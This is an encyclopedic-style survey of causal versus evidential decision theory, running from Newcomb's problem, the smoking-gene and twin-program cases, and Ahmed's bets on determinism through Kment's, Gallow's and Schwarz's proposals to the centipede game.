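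Fischer (2001), in *Newcomb's Problem*, goes further and argues that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals as true. He describes a man who can't bring himself to pick up a snake because of something that happened to him as a boy. Perhaps if he were to pick one up, that event would never have happened. He still can't pick one up today, because he can act only from the past he actually had. Fischer thinks the player is in a similar position. It may be true that if she took one box, the million would be there, but every future open to her continues the actual past. Whether or not that past put the million in the box, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Fischer would take one box, however, if the predictor couldn't possibly be wrong.

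Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, objected to an earlier version of this argument. Carlson argued that if the player can take one box, and the million would be there if she did, then she can bring about a situation in which it is there. Fischer rejects that step. His snake example offers only limited support, because the man can't pick up the snake, whereas the player can take either option. His argument depends mostly on the premise that only futures continuing the actual past give her reasons. Horgan would ask why a future in which a nearly perfect predictor makes a mistake should give her a reason either.

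### Arguing without assuming the answer

Horgan gave two parallel arguments about what the player has the power to do when the predictor is certain to be right. A two-boxer says that the contents are settled, so the player has the power to choose either between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 or between $1,000 and $0, depending on the contents. A one-boxer says that she has no power to make the prediction false, so she can choose only between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The two sides therefore still disagree when the argument is about power instead of counterfactuals. Horgan favored one box, but according to thiagovscoelho he came to regard the problem as a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rationality conflict.

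Some writers instead argue from a verdict on Newcomb's problem to a reading of "if". *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) defends one-boxing and says that, if one-boxing is correct, this also vindicates people who think God's knowledge depends counterfactually on what humans will do. A two-boxer could just as easily run the argument in reverse.

The friend who can see into the opaque box, and who would advise taking both boxes, provides a less circular test. EDT supports his advice given what he can see, because someone who already knows the contents learns nothing more about them from the choice. The two sides therefore agree about what the friend should say, but disagree about whether the player, who knows in advance what the friend would say, should act on it.

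*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes an odd case in which a player who follows EDT pays a large sum to avoid learning a fact that bears directly on her choice. Suppose the predictor threatens to show her what is in the opaque box unless she pays him $100,000. If he shows her, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and under EDT she should expect $11,000. If she pays, she will take only the opaque box, without knowing what is in it, and should expect $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000.

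This counts against EDT for anyone who thinks that free and relevant information can't make a decision worse, a principle that doesn't mention boxes or causes. An evidentialist can reply that the information is harmful here, since nearly everyone who looks finds an empty box. Two-boxers don't have to rely on dominance. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the causal version of the dominance principle but still recommend taking both boxes, because they think rational choice should be tied to guidance and to getting what is actually best.

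Each side also appeals to cases outside Newcomb's problem, where people may have firmer opinions about what to do.

### A gene for smoking

The best case for the causal reading is one in which a common cause produces both the act and the outcome. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke. They were wrong, but suppose a man lives in a world where that is true, and he knows it. He likes smoking a little and dreads cancer. The textbook chapter gives him these utilities:

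| | Cancer | No cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that he smokes and 0.2 given that he doesn't. Under EDT, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and not smoking is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so he should not smoke. On the causal reading, his probability of cancer, q, is the same whether or not he smokes. Smoking is worth 1 − 10q and not smoking is worth −10q, so smoking is better by 1.

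The causal answer looks right here. By giving up, he would lose a pleasure and do nothing for his health. He would only avoid bad news about a gene he already has or lacks. Fusco mentions a more ordinary case, in which someone stays away from a therapist because people who see therapists are more likely to be anxious.

Defenders of EDT usually accept that he should smoke and say that EDT, properly applied, recommends it. The gene influences his choice by giving him an urge to smoke, which he can notice before he decides. Once he has noticed it, smoking gives him no further evidence about the gene. If the urge puts his probability of cancer at 0.8 whether or not he acts on it, then under EDT smoking is worth −7 and not smoking is worth −8. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defense. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the general method as conditioning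 on whatever confounds the link between act and outcome, and says that sophisticated versions of EDT imitate CDT in this way.

The defense works only if the man knows his own motives. As thiagovscoelho recounts, Arif Ahmed, drawing on Lewis, points out that subconscious desires can move people too. José Luis Bermúdez answers that someone who doesn't know his own preferences can't work out what either theory recommends, so he never faces a conflict between them. That reply protects EDT from the example as philosophers state it, but it helps an ordinary smoker less if he isn't sure what he wants and has to decide anyway.

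Stalnaker had already described a mixed case in his letter, in which a man thinks it equally likely that a gene explains the whole correlation and that smoking causes cancer. Suppose, for example, that on either hypothesis the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking, and that he is as likely to smoke as not. If the gene is the explanation, smoking doesn't affect his probability of cancer, which is 0.5. The probability that he would get cancer if he smoked is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and if he didn't smoke it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. With the same utilities, smoking is worth −5.5 and not smoking is worth −3.5. He should give up smoking because it may cause cancer, but the possibility that the gene explains the correlation gives him no reason to.

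### Two copies of one program

Newcomb's problem also has a common cause, since the player's state of mind the night before led to both the prediction and her choice. Viger, Hoefer and Viger think this supports taking one box. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already gone. A rational person's states of mind fit together over time, and her choice belongs to the same extended process that the predictor studied. The smoker's gene isn't part of his reasoning, so a one-boxer can treat the two cases differently.

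The link through reasoning is tightest between two copies of a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose the copies run on machines far apart and receive the same inputs. Each copy can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each is designed to get as much money as possible for itself. Neither can affect what the other does.

On the causal reading, a copy holds the other's act fixed. If its credence that the other will send the million is p, then sending is worth $1,000,000p and taking is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, as in Newcomb's problem, so both copies take the $1,000. On the evidential reading, a copy uses probabilities conditional on its own act. Sending is then worth $1,000,000 and taking is worth $1,000, so both copies send and each gets a million.

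This is a stronger case for the evidential answer than Newcomb's problem is. No predictor rewards people for choosing a certain way, so a two-boxer can't explain the result by saying that someone has chosen to reward irrationality. The tickle defense doesn't help CDT either, because short of working out its own decision, a copy can't notice anything about itself that would stop the decision from being evidence about the other copy. Barring a malfunction, the two copies can't make different choices, yet the causal comparison depends on supposing that one takes while the other sends.

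A causal decision theorist can still make sense of that supposition. Following Lewis's recipe, the copy imagines a tiny divergence in its own machine just before it acts, with the other machine running as before. It would then get $1,000 more by taking the money. But the copy is certain that no such divergence will occur, and that if it takes the $1,000, the other copy will have done the same.

Some people want to smoke in the gene case and send the million in the twin case, and neither formula gives both answers without some adjustment. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a rule that gives both. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a chooser treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks what would follow if the function gave each possible output everywhere it is run. The other copy's act varies with the choice because it runs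 the same function, but the smoker holds the gene fixed because it doesn't depend on the function's output. However, to evaluate any option it doesn't choose, a copy has to suppose that its program gives an output that the program provably doesn't give.

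## Is what an act causes the same as what would happen if you did it?

A man wants a window broken and doesn't care who breaks it. Someone else has just thrown a rock that is certain to break it. If he throws his own rock, it will knock the other one aside and go through the glass instead. His throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whether or not he throws. Suppose he values a broken window at 10 and the effort of throwing at -2. He ends up with 8 if he throws and 10 if he doesn't, so he shouldn't throw.

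Brian Hedden used this case in a 2023 paper to separate two theories that most people treat as one. Gallow writes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Hedden thinks "counterfactual decision theory" differs from CDT "properly so-called" and is better. A follower of the counterfactual theory asks what would happen if she performed each act. Someone who takes "causal" literally asks what good results each act would cause. The man's throw would cause the window to break, so by the literal rule it is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Doing nothing causes nothing good and is worth 0, so he would throw and waste his effort.

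In another of Hedden's cases, an act is good in itself. A woman has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. The cook has already made dessert, and she thinks it equally likely to be cake or jello. She cares only about having a walk and which dessert she gets. She assigns 4 to a walk followed by cake, 2 to a walk followed by jello, 2 to sitting at home and getting cake, and 0 to sitting at home and getting jello. Her expected value would be 3 if she walked and 1 if she sat at home. But a walk doesn't cause itself and has no effect on dessert, so a rule that counted only effects would give her no reason to go.

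Hedden's remaining case is a bet on whether the past and the laws of nature settle what the bettor will do. This case is harder because it is no longer obvious what would happen if she acted differently.

### What the founders meant

Gallow replies that the founders of CDT were already using counterfactuals. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Howard Sobel and James Joyce all used them to state the theory. Brian Skyrms preferred not to, but accepted a counterfactual version once he had defined the counterfactuals his own way.

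Gallow thinks the theory is still causal, because causing something and influencing whether it happens are different relations. If the man throws his rock, he causes the window to break, and he should pay for the glass. But he doesn't influence whether it breaks, since it breaks either way. In Gallow's view, people are responsible for what they cause and control what they influence, and CDT is about control.

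Ordinary counterfactuals seem to depend on causal influence too. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adapts an example from Edgington in which a man turns down ticket 17 in a lottery drawn purely by chance, and 17 wins. It seems true that he would have won if he had bought the ticket. But if the lottery company used one of its two identical machines for the draw, it seems false that 17 would still have won if the company had used the other. The draw came after both choices, but people hold its result fixed only when they imagine changing something that didn't influence it.

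Hedden has some reason to read the theory differently. Lewis opened his 1981 paper on CDT with what the agent believes will "most tend to cause good results", and Kment still describes the theory's usual guiding idea as choosing the act whose effects have the highest expected value. But Lewis didn't distinguish sharply between causes and counterfactuals. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) quotes another 1981 paper in which Lewis says that counterfactuals convince two-boxers like him, and then defines the quantity he wants to maximize in terms of causal dependence.

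### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis's own formula shows how the theory handles the window and the walk. He called a full statement of how the things a chooser cares about depend on her available acts a dependency hypothesis. She usually doesn't know which of these hypotheses is true, so she spreads her credence over them. If K stands for a dependency hypothesis and V for value, the expected utility of an act A is:

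- the sum, over every K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

The woman with an hour to spare considers two hypotheses, each with a probability of 1/2: that she will get cake whatever she does, and that she will get jello whatever she does. Walking is worth 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3, and sitting at home is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1. The walk counts even though it doesn't cause itself, because V measures the value of the act and the hypothesis together.

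Suppose the man with the rock thinks the other rock might miss. He gives a probability of 0.9 to the window breaking whether or not he throws, and 0.1 to it breaking only if he throws. Throwing is worth 8 in both cases. Not throwing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so he still shouldn't throw. He should throw only if he thinks the second case has more than a 20 percent chance of being true.

Stalnaker's simpler formula gives the same numbers. The man is certain that the window would break if he threw, and his credence that it would break if he didn't is 0.9, so throwing is worth 1 × 8 = 8 and not throwing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The formulas agree whenever each act would have a definite outcome, provided that the outcomes are described to include everything the chooser cares about, including the act. Each dependency hypothesis is then just a list of counterfactuals, one for each act. To find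 the probability that an act would have a certain outcome, the chooser adds up the probabilities of all the lists in which it would have that outcome.

Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas can disagree when chance is involved. Gallow imagines someone who can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If she took the bet, she would lose either $99 or $100, but perhaps there is no fact about which. If so, she should give zero credence to both "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100". The bet then has a value of zero on Stalnaker's formula, the same as refusing it, so she may take it. Lewis avoided this by letting dependency hypotheses describe the chances that each act would produce. On his formula, the bet has an expected loss of $99.50.

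Joyce thought that even the chances might not be definite. He said, for example, that if a woman had had one more child than she ever does, there is no definite chance that the child would have become a dentist. He and Sobel therefore used a more general method, which spreads the probability of each possible situation over the ways things might have gone if someone had acted differently.

Hedden and Gallow's disagreement about the window and the walk is mostly about a name. By Gallow's account, Hedden accepts that on every existing version of CDT the man should not throw, and says that the only objection to Joyce's theory is "terminological". Hedden also favors the assumption that acts would have definite outcomes, and the formulas of Lewis and Stalnaker agree on that assumption. The formulas differ if the assumption fails. In that case Hedden also doubts that the outcomes would have definite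 chances, but Joyce had the same doubt and called himself a causal decision theorist.

### A different past or a broken law

Laws of nature are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and match at one time also match at all other times. Suppose the laws are deterministic and the walker took her umbrella. Then she takes it in every possible world with the same past and the same laws. To imagine that she left it at home, we have to imagine either a different past or a violation of those laws.

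Gallow sets out the problem as a conflict between four claims that all seem true:

- If she had left the umbrella, no law of nature would have been broken.
- If she had left the umbrella, the universe would have started out in the same state.
- If she had left the umbrella, something would have been different.
- If two things would have been true, then anything that follows from the pair of them would have been true as well.

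If the same deterministic laws held without exception and the world started in the same state, its history would be exactly the same, and she would still take the umbrella.

Lewis gave up the claim about the laws. His recipe makes a small change shortly before her choice, and that change has to break an actual law, which he called a miracle. Cian Dorr gives up the claim about the starting state. He thinks that if she had left the umbrella, the past would have looked the same to the naked eye but differed microscopically, all the way back. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes the same dilemma for Pearl's causal models. The usual counterfactuals in these models keep the background conditions and alter the causal laws, while backtracking counterfactuals do the reverse.

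Both answers have odd results. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells Dorr's example of Frank, who has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern during a debate, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake. On Dorr's account, the distant past would have been different, although nobody thinks that glasses of water influence the distant past.

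For CDT, the oddity can cost money. Suppose a chooser is certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. Gallow, adapting examples from Arif Ahmed, offers her two bets:

| | No law is ever broken | A law is broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-dollar bet | $10 | $0 |
| One-dollar bet | $1 | $11 |

She should take the ten-dollar bet, since she is certain it pays $10 and the other pays $1. But suppose she uses Lewis's counterfactuals. If she takes the ten-dollar bet, she thinks taking the other would have involved a broken law and paid $11. If she takes the one-dollar bet, she expects $1 and thinks the ten-dollar bet would have paid nothing. The one-dollar bet looks better by $1 in both cases, so according to CDT she should take it.

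Dorr's counterfactuals give her the right answer here. But she will go wrong in the same way if she knows how the universe started and the bets are about that instead.

A third possibility is that nothing would have been different whatever she did. Every act would then have the same expected utility, and CDT couldn't recommend anything.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed's best-known case of this kind uses a bet about the bettor. Let P be the claim that the state of the universe yesterday, together with the actual laws, determines that she takes Bet 2. She must take one of these bets, and she is certain that determinism is true:

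| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column. P is about yesterday and the laws, so she can't influence whether it is true. If her credence in P is p, then on Lewis's reading:

- Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT therefore recommends Bet 1, whatever p is. But if she takes Bet 1, yesterday's state determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you aren't taking that very bet. EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, so it recommends Bet 2.

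The way the bets are settled matters. If a bookmaker waited to see what she chose and worked out P from that, she would influence the payment even though she had no influence over P. Gallow rules this out in a similar case by supposing that an all-knowing deity offers the bets and pays in the afterlife.

Hedden's version keeps the same stakes but changes P to the proposition that the starting state and the laws, *whatever they are*, determine that she takes Bet 2. Hedden argued that CDT would still recommend Bet 1, because P concerns only the past and the laws, but that the counterfactual theory would recommend Bet 2.

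Gallow disagrees about both theories. With P worded this way, nobody can take Bet 1 while P is true, so Bet 1 can't win the $10 prize and doesn't dominate Bet 2. It is certain to lose $1. The value of Bet 2 depends on which bet she will take. If she takes Bet 2, she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1 instead, then on Lewis's account, taking Bet 2 would have required a small miracle. That world's laws wouldn't cover the miracle, so they wouldn't determine her choice, P would be false, and she would lose $10. If her credence that she will take Bet 2 is q, Bet 2 is therefore worth q − 10(1 − q), or 11q − 10. Bet 2 is worth more than Bet 1 only if q is above 9/11.

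So the advice depends on what she already expects to do, which is a separate problem. But she gets the same advice from Lewis's theory and Hedden's if both use Lewis's counterfactuals. Hedden could separate the theories by arguing that ordinary English counterfactuals let the past vary here while the causal reading doesn't, but Gallow notes that Hedden takes no position on that. Their dispute over determinism is therefore about how to read the counterfactuals, which causal decision theorists already disagree about.

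### Accepting the verdict, or refusing to give one

Some causal decision theorists could accept Bet 1. McNamara quotes Adam Elga, who points out that the standard argument for two-boxing applies equally well here. P is either true or false, the bettor has no influence over which, and she does better with Bet 1 either way. Elga thinks this puts people who sympathize with CDT under some pressure to take Bet 1.

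A two-boxer might answer that someone who takes both boxes could get lucky and find the million, while nobody who takes Bet 1 can win if determinism is true. This answer doesn't help her if she would also take both boxes when the predictor can't be wrong, because then nobody who takes both finds the million either.

Ahmed has a companion case whose result is harder to accept. An agent is almost certain that L is a deterministic law of nature. She can bet that L is true or that it is false, and she wins $1 if she is right. She can't influence whether L is true. If L is true and she bets on it, then on Lewis's account she would also have won by betting against it, because that would have required a violation of L. So her credence that a bet against L would win can't be lower than her credence that a bet on L would win. CDT therefore allows her to bet against something she is almost certain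 of. According to McNamara, even Elga agrees that at least one of Ahmed's two cases is a problem for CDT.

Joyce responds that a bettor whose act the past and the laws already determine isn't really facing a choice, and that she should evaluate her options only on the assumption that the past and the laws leave her act open. Joyce therefore recommends Bet 1 in a version of the bet where the bettor is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true.

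Kment objects with a bet on determinism. Betting that determinism is true pays $1,000,000 if it is and nothing if it isn't. Betting that it is false pays $1 if it is false and costs $1,000,000 if it is true. Someone who is 99 percent confident of determinism should surely bet on it, since that bet is worth $990,000 on average and the other loses about as much. But if she considers only the possibility that determinism is false, she will compare $1 with nothing and bet against determinism. Joyce could perhaps say that the bettor isn't facing a choice in this case either, but that would be a strange thing to say when she has a million dollars at stake.

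Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson still treat this as a choice, but they say that if the chooser is certain an act could have a given outcome only by breaking a law of nature, she should ignore that outcome. In Ahmed's bet, this removes the $10 win from Bet 1 and the $10 loss from Bet 2, so she compares losing $1 with winning $1 and takes Bet 2.

Kment argues that adding a coin makes their rule fail. In the example, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40 percent chance of landing heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each bet can now win or lose without breaking any laws, so there is nothing to leave out. On Lewis's reading, Bet 1 is worth 0.6p + 0.4 and Bet 2 is worth 0.6p, where p is the probability of P, so the rule favors Bet 1. But anyone who takes Bet 1 wins only 40 percent of the time,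 when the coin landed heads, because P is false for them, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins 60 percent of the time, when it landed tails, because P is true for them.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow rejects the fourth claim in the umbrella puzzle, about what follows from a pair of counterfactuals. If the walker had left her umbrella, no law would have been broken, and the universe would have started in the same state. But it doesn't follow that she would have taken the umbrella after all. With these counterfactuals, CDT recommends the ten-dollar bet whether the bets are about broken laws or the starting state, because neither depends on her choice.

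Gallow has to accept that a very common rule of inference sometimes fails. By this rule, if Ann would come to a party on Friday, and Bob would too, then both of them would be there. Anyone who plans this way then needs to know when the rule is safe to use.

An example that Gallow uses against Hedden makes the failure a little less surprising. A woman sends two photons toward a filter. Each photon will be in one of two states, one with a 90 percent chance of getting through and the other with a 10 percent chance. She can choose whether their states match, but chance decides which state each photon is in. Whatever she chooses, each photon has a 50 percent chance of getting through, so she has no control over either one. But she does have control over whether both get through, because the chance of that is 41 percent if their states match and 9 percent if they don't.

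Perhaps a chooser could similarly have no influence over either the past or the laws, yet have some influence over a claim about the two together, such as P. The photon example shows that we can't assume a chooser lacks control over a combination merely because she lacks control over each part. It doesn't show that the rule about counterfactuals fails, because it concerns control over chances.

### Letting the context decide

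McNamara thinks that Ahmed's cases expose a mistake about counterfactuals, not in CDT. Like Lewis, McNamara lets context settle what to hold fixed, and the relevant part of the context is the question under discussion. In the debate about Frank's law, the question is whether the law is true, so people hold the answer fixed and deny that a glass of water would have made Frank wrong. In a decision, the question corresponds to the columns of the decision table, and McNamara requires these to describe things that the chooser's act doesn't influence.

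McNamara's version of Ahmed's bet pays according to H, a description of the distant past. The chooser is almost certain of a deterministic law L. Together, L and H determine that she takes Bet 2, while L and the falsity of H determine that she takes Bet 1. A table with one column for H and one for its falsity looks just like Ahmed's, and it favors Bet 1. But this table describes the same bets:

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
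| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | loses $1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suppose her credence in L is 0.99 and she divides the rest equally between the other two columns. Bet 1 is then worth −0.99 + 0.05 − 0.005, a loss of about 95 cents, and Bet 2 is worth 0.99 + 0.005 − 0.05, a gain of about 95 cents, so CDT now recommends Bet 2.

McNamara's requirement rules out using the same trick to argue for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, with a table that has one column for a correct prediction and one for a mistake. The predictor has already made the prediction, so the player influences whether it is correct by choosing whether to match it. A contextualist can therefore still take both boxes.

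McNamara has to give up Lewis's idea that a dependency hypothesis is as specific as possible. A hypothesis that included the whole past and all the laws would determine the act, so there would be no way to evaluate the alternatives. But with less specific hypotheses, two accurate tables can support opposite choices, as they do for Ahmed's bet. McNamara treats the counterfactuals as indeterminate in such cases and adds a step that is supposed to lead to Bet 2. The theory badly needs this step, because although context can explain why two people mean different things by "if", the bettor still has to choose, and redrawing her table doesn't change what she will win.

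### Asking what the past allows

Kment instead changes the decision rule. Under the new rule, a chooser should hold fixed everything that her decision doesn't influence and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. In Ahmed's bet, she first assumes that the past and the laws allow Bet 1. Since she is certain of determinism, she concludes that they determine Bet 1, so P is false and she would lose $1. She then assumes that they allow Bet 2, which means they determine Bet 2, so P is true and she would win $1. She therefore takes Bet 2.

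This rule agrees with EDT for someone who is certain that facts outside her influence settle what she will do, and with CDT for someone who is certain that they don't. If she is unsure, the value of an act A is a weighted average:

- w × (A's value under EDT if those facts settle her act) + (1 − w) × (A's value under CDT if they don't)

The weight, w, is her credence that the facts settle her act, given that they allow A.

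Kment's rule rejects Bet 1 even though Bet 1 dominates Bet 2, so Kment has to give up dominance as a general principle. The replacement applies only if each column is equally probable given that the past and the laws allow one act and given that they allow the other. It doesn't apply here, because P has probability 0 given that they allow Bet 1 and probability 1 given that they allow Bet 2.

In Newcomb's problem, a player who follows Kment's rule takes one box if she is certain that the past and the laws settle her choice. One box is then worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000, as under EDT. Suppose instead she is certain that the past and the laws don't settle her choice, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there. One box is then worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000, so she takes both.

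The change between these answers can be abrupt. She might think that the past gives one of the acts a 99 percent chance, then 99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent. The past would still allow both acts, and the values would stay at $500,000 and $501,000 until she became certain that the past left no chance of the other act. Then they would jump. Kment replies that the jump is to be expected, because until then she could learn that the past allows an act without learning whether she will perform it.

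The rule can favor taking one box even if the player thinks that the past and the laws are very unlikely to settle her choice. Suppose she thinks the chance that they do is only 1 percent, and that she is equally likely to take one box or both. There is then a 0.5 percent chance that they rule out whichever act she is evaluating, so w is about 0.005. One box is worth about 0.005 × $990,000 + 0.995 × $500,000, or roughly $502,500, while both are worth about 0.005 × $11,000 + 0.995 × $501,000, or roughly $498,500. With these numbers, she should take both boxes only if she thinks the chance that the past and the laws settle her choice is below about 0.2 percent.

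## If you had acted otherwise, what would your reasons have been?

Determinism makes it hard to say what the past would have been like if someone had acted differently. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz (2019) raises a similar difficulty about the chooser's motives, which arises whether or not determinism is true. Schwarz generally accepts CDT and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but worries about how to spell the theory out.

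Suppose a woman is going to do B because she has every reason to. To compare B with A, she asks what would happen if she did A. Perhaps she would do A with her present beliefs and desires, in which case something like a glitch in her brain must have caused it. Or perhaps she would have had different beliefs and desires, which made A the sensible choice. Schwarz thinks both answers lead to trouble.

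### The cliff and the review

A man who is afraid of heights is deciding whether to walk to the edge of a cliff. Suppose he assigns a utility of 0 to staying away and −10 to standing at the edge in terror. If he weren't afraid, he would enjoy the view, which would be worth 5. But he is afraid, so he should stay away.

But if he imagines having motives that support going, he imagines being unafraid. Going then seems worth 5, so he concludes that he should go. When he gets there he will be terrified, because deciding to walk to a cliff doesn't cure a fear of heights. He has treated his fear as something he can choose along with the act.

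If he instead imagines going with his present motives, he is walking toward a cliff for no reason he can understand. Schwarz expects that he would quickly turn around, puzzled and disturbed, and seek medical advice. Suppose that is worth −1. Staying away still looks better, but −1 is the value of a walk he abandons, and he wanted to know what it would be like to go to the edge. This can lead him to choose wrongly if he has to go somewhere and the only other outing is to a museum that bores him, worth −3. He should choose the museum, since −3 is better than −10, but he would set out for the cliff because he has valued that walk at −1.

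Schwarz's other example is Professor Procrastinate. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) describes him as a familiar character in philosophical work on people who predict that they will fail to do what they have strong reason to do. An editor asks him to write a review. He knows that he will never finish it if he accepts, and he has no control over his future motivation, so he sensibly declines.

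Suppose a finished review from him is worth 10. If he declines, someone else will write a slightly worse one, worth 5. If he accepts and doesn't finish, the result is worth 0. If he had accepted, he would presumably have believed that he would finish. If that belief wasn't a glitch too, then perhaps he would have had a stronger sense of duty and would have finished. On that assumption, accepting is worth 10, so he should accept. But he then doesn't finish, and the editor gets nothing.

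Imagining that he accepts through a glitch isn't much better. He might be so puzzled by his own email that he would withdraw the next morning. The comparison would then leave out the months the editor would spend waiting for him.

Schwarz also objects that if we always imagine motives that support the act, then a person would maximize expected utility whatever she did. But surely people can sometimes make choices that don't maximize it.

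As a compromise, we could say that if the man went to the cliff, there would be some chance that his motives were different and some chance of a glitch. If the chances are equal, going is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, so he should still go. Changing the chances can't produce the −10 he needs, because any weighted average of 5 and −1 lies between those two numbers.

### The pink shirt

Gallow replied in the comments on Schwarz's post with a puzzle learned from the philosopher Ned Hall. A man says that if he had worn a pink shirt today, his colleague wouldn't have noticed. This could easily be true if the colleague pays little attention to clothes. But if we imagine a tiny miracle that turns his shirt pink while he is wearing it, the colleague would certainly notice. So we imagine instead that he put on a pink shirt that morning.

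Gallow's explanation is that when people suppose something, they hold certain other facts fixed, such as the fact that shirts don't change color. For decisions, Gallow suggests holding fixed that making a choice doesn't suddenly change the chooser's beliefs and desires, and that she makes it for reasons that continue to motivate her until she has finished. These don't have to be her strongest reasons. So if the man goes to the edge, he goes for the view, still afraid, and doesn't turn back, which makes going worth −10. If we also hold fixed that the professor can't stick to his plans, accepting is worth 0. Both men now get the right advice.

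Gallow conceded that this can seem ad hoc without a theory of where the fixed facts come from. Those facts may depend on how we divide up a decision. If the review is due in 30 minutes, we might treat writing it as a single option and ignore the possibility that the professor gets bored halfway. Or we might say that he can only choose to start writing and will have to decide in ten minutes whether to continue, in which case his boredom matters.

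Schwarz replied that assumptions that make sense of ordinary counterfactuals can be illegitimate in a decision. For instance, the natural reading of the shirt example backtracks to that morning. Schwarz also asked about a man who has no reason to go to the cliff and strong reasons not to. Gallow's assumptions rule out his turning around, but what would he say if someone asked where he was going? If he notices that he is making a bizarre mistake, why isn't he troubled? If he doesn't, has he become unable to reflect on his choices, or deluded about what he wants?

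This objection matters less in practice than in theory. People rarely consider an option unless there is some reason to choose it, and in those cases Gallow's assumptions give a sensible picture of what would happen. But CDT is supposed to assign a value to every available act, including the pointless ones.

### A game that should end at once

Motives are harder to avoid in a game, because another player may see an unexpected move and have to work out the reason for it. The standard example is the centipede game, from Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). In *The Power of Paradox*, Brandenburger (2001) tells it as a story about two stacks of coins.

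Ann has a stack of $2 and a stack of $1 in front of her. She can take the larger stack and leave Bob the smaller, which ends the game, or pass both stacks to him. Each time a player passes, an umpire adds $2. Bob then has the same choice, and if he passes, Ann has one more turn. In the three-move version, these are the possible results:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
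| Ann takes on her first turn | $2 | $1 |
| Ann passes, Bob takes | $1 | $4 |
| Both pass, Ann takes on her second turn | $4 | $3 |
| Everyone passes | $3 | $6 |

Backward induction solves such games from the end. On her second turn, Ann would take, since $4 is more than $3. Bob can work this out, so he would take on his turn, because he expects $4 if he takes and $3 if he passes. Ann can work that out too, so she takes at once, because she expects $2 if she takes and $1 if she passes. They leave with $3 between them, although they could have had $7 or $9.

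People in laboratory experiments don't usually play this way, and Ann doesn't have to be irrational to pass. Rosenthal thought players should treat a game like this as an ordinary decision problem and assign probabilities to each other's later choices. If Ann thinks Bob will pass with probability r, and she plans to take on her second turn, passing is worth (1 − r) × 1 + r × 4, or 1 + 3r dollars, which is more than $2 when r is above 1/3.

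Brandenburger gives an example in which Ann has good reason to expect Bob to pass. She believes Bob thinks there is a 50 percent chance she would pass on her second turn. Passing would then be worth 0.5 × $3 + 0.5 × $6 = $4.50 to him, which is more than the $4 he gets by taking. So Ann passes on her first turn, hoping to collect $4 on her second. Both players are rational and each believes the other is, but Ann thinks Bob has doubts about her rationality.

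The argument for stopping at once needs a stronger assumption to rule out bluffs of this kind. This assumption, called common belief in rationality, is that each player is rational, believes that the other is rational, believes that the other believes this, and so on.

### What should Bob believe?

Ann stops because of what Bob would do on his turn. But Bob gets a turn only if Ann passes, and on this argument she won't pass if the assumption about rationality is true. So if Bob does get a turn, he has seen something the assumption ruled out.

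Bob's choice depends on how he interprets Ann's pass. If he thinks she would pass again with probability q, passing is worth 3 + 3q dollars to him, and he should pass if q is above 1/3. In lecture slides on a similar game, Pacuit and Roy list two explanations for a move like Ann's: she may have made a mistake, or she may not have believed that Bob would reason as in the argument. Either way, the players no longer share the assumption they started with.

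Reinhard Selten, a German economist, treated unexpected moves as slips in a 1975 paper. In this approach, known as the trembling hand, each player has a tiny chance of accidentally making the wrong move on every turn, and one slip doesn't make another more likely. As with Schwarz's glitch, Ann's motives stay the same. If the chance of a slip is 1 percent, Bob should expect 0.99 × $3 + 0.01 × $6 = $3.03 from passing, so he takes the $4. Ann should expect about $1.03 from passing, so she takes the $2.

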